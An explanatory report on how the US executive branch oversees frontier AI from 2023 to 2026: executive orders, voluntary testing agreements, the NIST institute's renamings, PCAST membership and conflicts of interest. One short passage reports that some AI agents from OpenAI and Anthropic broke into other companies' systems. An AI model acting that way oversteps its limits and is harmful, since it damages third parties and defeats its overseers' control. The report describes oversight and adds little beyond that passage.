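# Executive-Branch Oversight of Frontier AI in the United States

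## How federal oversight of frontier AI is organised, and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These models can write software, answer questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network. Several US federal bodies test the models, advise the government about them or negotiate with their developers. None has a general power to decide whether a developer may release a model, because Congress has never passed a law granting it. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) still wrote of "the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" on 2 December 2026.

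American law defines artificial intelligence but not frontier AI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* cover any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, which includes both film recommenders and models that find flaws in software. Overseeing only frontier AI therefore requires a narrower definition. Lawmakers have tended to base theirs on the amount of computation used in training. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead relies on a classified threshold of cyber capability. Computation is easy to count before anyone has tested the model, but it is a rough guide to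 what the model can do. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to get access to the model and test it first.

### What Congress can do, and what a president can do alone

Congress makes laws and provides funding. It could require developers to submit models for testing, create a licensing agency and set penalties. The executive branch (the president, departments and agencies) carries out existing laws.

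A president can still do a fair amount. He can direct agencies' own work, as Trump did in June 2026 when he told them to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems. He can also set conditions on what the government buys. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which allows agencies to buy only large language models that meet the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, covers this order. A developer that does not want federal customers can ignore it. Agencies can also publish guidance and test results, convene companies and experts, and enforce laws that predate modern AI, such as those against computer fraud or deceptive business practices.

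Presidents exercise much of this oversight through executive orders. Ballotpedia's page on one such order, *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence*, defines them as directives to executive-branch officials to take or stop some action. Each has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and cites the president's authority for issuing it. An order can bind a company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

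The standard closing provisions of an executive order reflect these limits. Agencies must carry out Executive Order 14409 "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). The appropriations clause has practical effects. In the order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities. A month later, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

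State AI laws are the clearest case of a president needing Congress to get what he wanted. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast, it directed a Justice Department task force to challenge the state laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Trump could not cancel the laws himself, and the law firm Lathrop GPM told its clients in June 2026 that they would stay enforceable until courts ruled or Congress acted.

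### Why the arrangements are mostly voluntary

In pre-deployment evaluation, an outside party tests a model before its developer releases it. No federal statute imposes a general duty on developers to provide unreleased models for testing, so an agency that wants to test one usually has to ask the developer for access.

Developers have some reason to take part. The Congressional Research Service mentions closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies as a benefit. McDermott expects that dealings with the government under the June 2026 order may affect a developer's competitive position. It also sees a risk that the voluntary framework will become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a company when deciding whether it was negligent. Declining would then put a developer at a legal disadvantage, even though no statute required anyone to take part. The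 drawback of joining is that officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements with the government's AI evaluation institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The developer whose model would do worst in a test has the strongest reason to avoid one, but among the best-known American companies this has so far been less of a problem than what happens after a bad result. NIST describes the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", so each company still decides whether to fix a model or hold it back. The public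 may never learn of the result either, since the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### From the commitments of 2023 to the task force of 2026

The Biden administration's oversight began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, and to help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The nearest thing to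 a sanction was that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose public statements deceive consumers.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), which takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, compared with three for Executive Order 14409. Biden's order went well beyond frontier models, giving agencies tasks on safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and diplomacy. On frontier AI, it told NIST to develop guidelines for testing and red-teaming. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose the order's one requirement on frontier developers, that they report on very large training runs. His administration also set up the institute, then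 called the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST.

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which revoked many of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. McDermott credits this second order with revoking the earlier AI policies, which is slightly inaccurate because Biden's order had already been revoked. Executive Order 14179 required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump also gave three advisers, for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security, 180 days to deliver an action plan.

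The White House published the result, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025. It has three parts, on speeding up innovation, building infrastructure such as data centres, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) counts nearly a hundred federal actions in the plan. An action plan has even less legal force than an executive order, because it consists of recommendations that agencies have to carry out with their existing powers and money, but it can still redirect an agency's work. The plan's main theme was removing regulation, but it kept government testing of frontier models and gave the institute the lead in evaluating them for national security risks. When NIST announced its new agreements with companies in May 2026, it said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the plan and the commerce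 secretary's instructions.

Almost a year passed before the administration issued an order specifically on frontier models. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, but Congress did not enact one. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is the basis for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and for voluntary government access to the strongest models before their release. Three days later he replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies with his own (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026).

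The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards AI security, such as protecting against cyberattacks. The range of subjects also narrowed, from eight broad areas to one. But the Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in Biden's, and officials under both presidents sought an early look at the most capable models. On that point, the policy of 2026 seems closer to that of 2023 than the revocation in between would suggest. The larger difference is that Biden's order contained a compulsory reporting duty, while Trump's states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

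By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, executives of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

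The name comes from another order that Trump signed on 29 September, which requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so it doesn't create a new technical category (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Statutes keep the old wording and agencies need not rewrite earlier documents, so both sets of terms appear in federal papers from late 2026. The institute, which had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it asked for public comment on a draft about "SI-driven uplift" (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating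 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

Congress may change the arrangement. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, is rewriting the bill to widen incident reporting and add audit requirements, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers, but the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other the White House.

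### The bodies and their powers

The table lists the main federal bodies as of late 2026. In the last column, "no" means that the body cannot order a private AI developer to submit a model for testing or to withhold it.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | White House | Executive order | No; it gives advice |
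| National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee | Commerce Department | Statute (15 U.S.C. 9414) | No; it gives advice |
| The institute (CAISI, now CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Directions from the commerce secretary; agreements with companies | No; it tests models that developers choose to provide |
| National Security Agency (NSA), for the classified cyber test | Defense Department | Executive Order 14409 | No; developers take part voluntarily |
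| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Statute; Executive Order 14409 for its AI tasks | No; its binding directives go to civilian federal agencies |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | Executive Order 14409 | No; companies collaborate voluntarily |
| Super Intelligence Force | White House | Presidential announcement and a charter | No; it coordinates and reports |
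| Federal Trade Commission | None; it is a separate commission | Statute | Yes, in investigations and in cases of unfair or deceptive practices |
| Justice Department | None; it is a cabinet department | Federal criminal and civil statutes | Yes, through investigations and the courts |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Export-control statute | Yes, over exports of controlled technology |

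The institute and the NSA are the bodies that examine models closely, but neither can order a developer to act on the findings. The FTC and the Justice Department can issue binding demands, but only over a possible breach of a law that Congress wrote for other purposes, and a model can be dangerous without its developer having broken any such law. The Super Intelligence Force does not bring examination and enforcement together. Clayton told the broadcaster CNBC that enforcement against any AI wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

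The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such a step affects companies' willingness to cooperate under a voluntary order.

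## Advisory councils: who creates them, who sits on them and what happens to their advice

Two of the bodies in the table above, PCAST and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, exist only to give advice. A federal advisory committee brings together company executives, academics and other outsiders to study a question and send nonbinding recommendations to the president or an agency. Committees still matter for frontier AI because a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and a committee is one of the formal ways officials can obtain it. Committees also give those companies a say in how the government treats them.

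The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists ten executive-branch groups with an oversight or advisory role in AI. Eight are offices or committees staffed mainly by federal officials, such as the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The other two, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and the National AI Advisory Committee, consist mainly of people from outside government. The report covers the federal government's own use of AI, so its list is a rough guide to who advises on frontier AI. None of the ten groups focuses mainly on frontier models.

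### From charter to expiry

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after complaints that industries were advising agencies behind closed doors. It covers groups that Congress, the president or an agency sets up or uses to get collective advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. More than 1,000 groups are subject to the Act, according to The Fulcrum.

Congress can create an advisory committee by statute, the president by executive order, and an agency head on his or her own initiative. A new president can abolish a committee that a predecessor created by order, but only Congress can abolish one created by statute.

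Before its first meeting, a committee must file a charter that sets out its purpose, its expected cost and the official it reports to. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Courts disagree about whether they can enforce such a loose standard, but in 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, had violated it.

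The Act has little detail on members' financial interests, which mostly fall under general ethics law. Experts who join a committee to give their own judgement usually become "special government employees", a kind of temporary official. They must disclose their finances to the agency, and a criminal statute bars them from particular matters that affect those finances. This restriction has large gaps. An agency can waive it if the need for a member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict of interest. Ethics regulations also let members work on matters that affect their employer's whole industry, although this exception does not cover shares they own. The statute does not apply to "representative" members, who join to speak for an industry or another group.

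Agencies announce committee meetings in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead. A federal official attends each meeting and can adjourn it. The public can request the committee's papers and watch its meetings, except when the committee discusses classified information, trade secrets or a few other protected subjects. Under Biden, PCAST followed these steps for its own report on AI in scientific research. It livestreamed the meeting of 23 April 2024 at which members considered the report for approval, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). It also posted the notice, the agenda and the public's written comments online. PCAST's published rules limited public speakers to two minutes each and ten minutes in total, though anyone could submit up to ten pages in writing.

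A committee's work usually ends in a report, which the government may ignore. If the committee advises the president, however, the Act requires him to tell Congress, within a year of receiving a public report, what he proposes to do about the recommendations or why he proposes to do nothing. When Trump re-established PCAST, he delegated his other duties under the Act to the energy secretary but kept this one (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025).

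Committees expire after two years unless someone renews them or a statute sets a longer term. Presidents tend to renew theirs in batches. In September 2025, Trump extended 22 committees to 30 September 2027 through Executive Order 14354 (White House, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025). They include PCAST, the advisory council on HIV/AIDS and several committees for national monuments.

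The second Trump administration has terminated more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The administration also closed a committee on how the government could use AI responsibly. The Fulcrum reports that this committee started work around October 2024 and that its members received the email ending it on 25 February 2025.

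### Groups that work outside the Act

The simplest way to avoid these rules is to appoint only federal officials, which is why the interagency AI committees on GAO's list can meet in private. In 2005, in a case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders can participate in such a group without bringing it under the Act, as long as they have no vote or veto. By that reasoning, the Super Intelligence Force, which has a few outside participants, would probably be exempt too.

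Congress has also exempted committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve from the Act, and the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the homeland security secretary exempt committees that he or she creates under it. The Act covers only advice from a group, so an agency that met five AI developers separately about the same question would not have to give the public notice or minutes. Subcommittees can usually meet in private as long as they report to the full committee, which is then supposed to debate their findings in public.

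### The National Security Commission on AI and its $32 billion

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a defence bill of August 2018, to work out what the United States should do about AI for the sake of national security. Senior members of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google.

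The commission at first held that the Act did not apply to it, and it worked largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access to the commission's meetings and records. In June 2020, more than halfway through the commission's existence, a federal judge ruled that it had to follow the Act. The commission published its final report of over 700 pages in March 2021 and closed that October.

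One of the report's main recommendations was for the government to double its spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. A bipartisan group of senators took up the figure, calling for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research. PCAST's co-chair, Maria Zuber, welcomed their call at a council meeting in November 2024, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). She thought PCAST was well placed to argue for the funding because it had discussed AI with the president several times, and she presented a letter asking him to prioritise research funding.

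Federal spending on AI fell far short of what the commission had recommended. In a February 2026 letter to PCAST's new co-chairs, members of Congress including Representative Foushee (2026) put the spending at $3.3 billion over the past five years, which they called roughly a tenth of the recommended amount. The comparison is a bit confused, because it sets a five-year total against a target for a single year. A tenth is about right if $3.3 billion is really a yearly figure, but if it is a five-year total, average yearly spending was closer to a fiftieth of the target.

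President Trump's budget proposal for 2026 would instead have cut all federal research and development by 22 percent, according to Foushee, although Congress rejected the deep cuts to the science agencies. A commission that Congress had created, a group of senators and a presidential council all wanted much more research money, but neither Congress nor two successive presidents provided nearly as much as they wanted.

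Some of the commission's other ideas did better. It called for a 40 percent tax credit for building chip factories in the United States, and Congress enacted one of 25 percent in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The chip industry was also lobbying hard for a tax credit, so it is difficult to know how much the commission influenced Congress.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Commerce Department to set up a standing committee on AI, according to ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*. The Act became law in January 2021, and GAO dates the committee to April 2022. The committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a small White House unit that coordinates federal AI programmes. Its very broad remit includes American competitiveness, the state of the science, jobs, international cooperation,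 legal rights and whether the government's own AI programmes are well managed. NIST, which provides its staff support, describes the members as leaders from universities, non-profits, civil society and the private sector.

The committee produced many short papers instead of one large report. By October 2024 the government's web page *National AI Advisory Committee* listed findings on AI safety and recommendations on federal AI purchasing and on public reporting about high-risk uses of AI. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the committee voted for a draft report to the new administration. Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) reports that the draft covered ten priority areas and was intended in part to start a dialogue with the administration's AI officials. Its first recurring theme was competitiveness and innovation,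 also the new president's main interest in AI.

It is unclear how far that dialogue got or whether the committee still meets. GAO included it in its September 2025 count. In January 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing to help prepare to renew the law that established it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Trump cannot abolish the committee by executive order, and the statute exempts it from the usual two-year expiry. But it can still do very little if officials leave its seats empty or don't call meetings.

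### The Homeland Security Department's board

Of the advisory bodies, the AI Safety and Security Board had the most direct access to the frontier companies. In his October 2023 executive order, Biden directed the homeland security secretary to create it, and in April 2024 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent, Alphabet, along with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies make the chips that AI models run on. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials also sat on the board.

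The board advised on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and airlines. Biden's order placed it under the part of the Homeland Security Act that allows the secretary to exempt a committee from the rules on open meetings and records. There is a reasonable case for such an exemption, since discussing in public how someone might attack a power grid could help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from seeing what company chiefs ask of the department that hosts them.

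In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that suggested responsibilities for each kind of organisation involved. For example, it suggested that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. The board lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Press reports from that week described a memo in which the department's acting secretary ended all memberships of its advisory committees. The board is not among the ten groups GAO listed in September 2025.

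### PCAST and its members

Presidents have had councils of science advisers since Franklin Roosevelt created one in 1933. Trump set up the current President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) through Executive Order 14177 on 23 January 2025. It advises him on science, technology, education and innovation, and can have up to 24 members. The outside members are unpaid, and the Energy Department covers the council's costs. The council can form technical advisory groups, and its co-chairs can request security clearances so that members can advise on classified matters. Agencies, but not companies, must give the council scientific and technical information when the co-chairs request it, as far as the law permits.

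The council showed little sign of activity for more than a year. In February 2026, Foushee and other members of Congress complained that they could find no recent public record of its progress or membership. The White House named the first 13 members the following month in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Pam Bondi, a former attorney general, was joining by late May, according to MLex's *Former US AI czar welcomes Pam Bondi to presidential tech council* (2026). In welcoming her, Sacks spoke of clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles" that he blamed on state legislatures and politicians in Washington.

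The first 13 advisors are mostly technology executives. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) describes each advisor's business interests. The table groups the advisors by their main link to AI as of March 2026.

| Link to AI | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that build frontier models | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta); Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google) |
| Investment in AI companies | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI); Fred Ehrsam (Paradigm, a cryptocurrency and AI fund) |
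| Chips, servers and cloud computing | Jensen Huang (Nvidia); Lisa Su (AMD); Michael Dell (Dell Technologies); Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
| Electricity for data centres | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo, nuclear fission); Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Looser links | David Friedberg (an investor in agricultural technology and biotechnology); John Martinis (a physicist and co-founder of a quantum computing company) |

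The claim that all 13 have a financial stake in AI seems a little strong for the last two, but for most of the others it is, if anything, an understatement. According to R&D World, nearly 90 percent of Nvidia's $216 billion in revenue last year came from data centres and AI. Oracle, the only company with two seats, has an agreement with OpenAI for AI infrastructure worth more than $300 billion over five years. Some members' companies also do business with each other. Meta, for example, has a deal with Oklo for 1.2 gigawatts of nuclear power for its data centres.

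Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump had left out Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk. No Anthropic executive is among the first 13 members either. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chiefs sat on the Homeland Security board, therefore had no one of their own on PCAST, although OpenAI's investors and suppliers did.

*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) compared the new group with earlier councils. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists, five were heads of research or chief technology officers from industry, and only two were chief executives. Taylor found a similar pattern under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The new group had one university scientist, Martinis, but the White House promised more appointments, so the balance may have changed since.

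### The risk report of October 2026

On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a report from PCAST on the risks of AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the three areas it is to cover as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Dual-use capabilities can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. For instance, a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The White House has said little about what the third area includes. It presumably covers whether developers can keep their systems within set limits, and who is responsible for the damage when they fail.

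The White House's account of the meeting, carried by NDTV, does not rule out the council evaluating other concerns. According to that account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules. PCAST could still recommend some, since its order does not limit what it may advise.

The report does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. The task force's own 120-day deadline falls around 12 February 2027. It would make sense for PCAST to deliver before then, but published accounts of the meeting mention no separate deadline for it. Earlier in the year, R&D World's *A science council without scientists* had predicted PCAST's first recommendations within 90 days, but Executive Order 14177 sets no such deadline.

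If PCAST sends the president a public report, the Act gives him a year to tell Congress how he will respond. If PCAST sends the report only to the task force, or keeps it classified, he may not have to give Congress a response.

### Should the companies' own leaders advise on AI risk?

People who run AI and chip companies can tell officials how fast capabilities are growing, what the next generation of data centres will make possible and which safeguards engineers could build. Several members also have strong technical records. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), and Martinis has a Nobel Prize. Chief executives can also make commitments on behalf of their companies, which a professor cannot. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair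 of tech advisory council* said Sacks's new role would include closer engagement with the big technology companies.

Critics reply that these members would be advising on the oversight of their own businesses. In a statement that R&D World quotes, Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said, "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." The charge about credentials is unfair to at least four of the 13, but the one about conflicts of interest is harder to dismiss. Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Google is fighting the federal government in several competition cases.

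The argument that PCAST needs people who know AI also supports choosing different members from those Trump appointed. Earlier presidents got industry expertise from heads of research and chief technology officers, who usually know more technical detail than chief executives and have less of their personal fortune at stake. The need for expertise also does not explain why the council has almost no independent researchers. Many academics study how models fail, and few would lose money if PCAST recommended strict rules.

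How much the conflict of interest matters probably depends on the risk area. In cybersecurity, the members' interests mostly match the public's. Meta, Google and Oracle operate some of the world's largest computer networks and don't want anyone breaking into them, though they may still prefer remedies they can sell.

On biosecurity, the council does not have the same conflict of interest, but it also lacks expertise. None of the first 13 members is known mainly for work on dangerous pathogens or public health, and Friedberg's biotechnology investments are about the closest connection. The council's order allows it to fill the gap through a technical advisory group, but such a group could probably do most of its work in private.

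The conflict is most serious for model control and accountability. A recommendation that developers must report incidents, submit to audits or pay for the damage their systems cause would apply directly to Meta and Google. It would also affect OpenAI, in which Andreessen's firm has invested and on which Oracle depends for a very large contract. Ethics law may not keep these members out of the discussion, because its rule on particular matters often doesn't cover broad policy advice. A waiver could allow much of the advice that the rule does cover.

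Sacks has a further conflict because he co-chairs PCAST, which will write the report, and is also an outside participant in the task force that requested it, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. His dual role may help the two groups work together, but it makes PCAST a less independent check on the task force. Officials cited in the same article say the task force intends to leave the management of AI risk mainly to industry.

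## How the AI Safety Institute was founded and what its changes of name changed

Unlike PCAST, which can advise the president on frontier models but has no laboratory to test them, the institute has technical staff who do the testing. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, held in England. Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute at around the same time.

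Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, created the American AI Safety Institute to carry out the testing work that Biden's executive order gave NIST. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the institute as established under that order, which is only loosely right because the order doesn't mention an institute. Congress passed no law setting it up, so a later commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was able to rename it and rewrite its tasks in a press statement in June 2025.

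### What NIST can and cannot do

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. The agency helps keep the country's official time, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and writes cybersecurity guidance. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also required it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. NIST was a fairly natural home for the institute because it had experience with AI, companies were used to working with it, and Raimondo already controlled it.

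Measurement can influence companies even when it isn't binding. For more than twenty years NIST has tested face recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and it publishes each product's error rates. A developer with a poor score may lose customers. Other bodies can also attach legal consequences to what NIST writes. Federal agencies must use encryption products that pass tests against a NIST standard, so companies that want to sell to them get their products tested. Texas's 2025 AI law lets a company cite its compliance with NIST's AI risk framework in its defence.

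But NIST has no power to demand a frontier model, stop its release, order changes to it or fine its developer. Congress could grant such powers. In 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center, it passed a law that lets NIST subpoena evidence when investigating why a building failed, though NIST has no equivalent power over AI models.

This weakness probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, since they risk less by showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot punish them. They still take some risk, because the institute can pass on what it learns. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that the institute would coordinate with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which has compulsory powers over exports.

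### The first design

In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, as the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI risk framework, became its chief technology officer. That April, Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. His appointment suggested that the institute would look at the risk of people losing control of AI systems as well as misusing them.

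In May 2024, the institute set out plans to test advanced models, write guidelines for developers and evaluators, research safety, and work with similar institutes abroad. Its main early publication was draft guidance from July 2024 on managing the misuse of general-purpose models with dual-use capabilities. In the draft, the institute asked developers to estimate which dangerous capabilities a planned model might have before building it, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only once they had managed that risk. After release, it asked them to watch for misuse and tell the public about their methods.

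The institute issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse in January 2025, days before Trump took office. NIST then seems to have turned to other work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the institute's guidelines on automated evaluations, statistical models for evaluations, and monitoring after deployment, but not the misuse guidance.

#### The consortium

NIST also set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium so that companies, universities and non-profits could contribute to the institute's research and guidelines. The consortium began work in January 2024, and more than 280 organisations joined. Members sign cooperative research and development agreements, the standard federal contract for joint research. The original working groups covered risk management for generative AI, AI-generated content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security.

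On 29 May 2026, NIST changed the consortium's name to the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, implying that they had slowed or stopped. FedScoop saw the change as part of a trend away from safety. That description fits the stated aims, but it fits the work less well, since most of the six task groups NIST announced deal with testing, risk assessment and documentation. NIST also restarted the earlier consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another group is looking for ways to reduce misinformation and flawed reasoning in models that intelligence analysts use, even though the administration had told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation from the agency's risk framework.

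#### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of federal agencies, to combine the institute's access to models with other agencies' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's staff can run a model through thousands of questions about pathogens, for instance, but they need specialists to judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon. Some of that knowledge is classified, so the government can't simply hire outside reviewers to supply it.

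The taskforce outlasted the change of president. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the institute as chair and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health as members. It gave the taskforce the goals of organising joint testing, using the agencies' expertise in evaluations, and passing the findings to national security officials. The institute gains no new power over developers from the taskforce, but the taskforce's findings can reach agencies that have such powers.

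#### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave the institute its clearest role, as the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. Developers would otherwise have had to handle requests from several agencies for the same model. If the institute or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would also tell the developer and recommend what to do.

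The memorandum required the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests would cover a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions autonomously, and automate the development of other models with these abilities. The NSA and the Energy Department were to handle classified testing of cyber and nuclear risks.

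When Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, the institute's role as point of contact no longer depended on it, because Lutnick had assigned the role himself a year earlier. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, still cited Lutnick's decision.

### The international network

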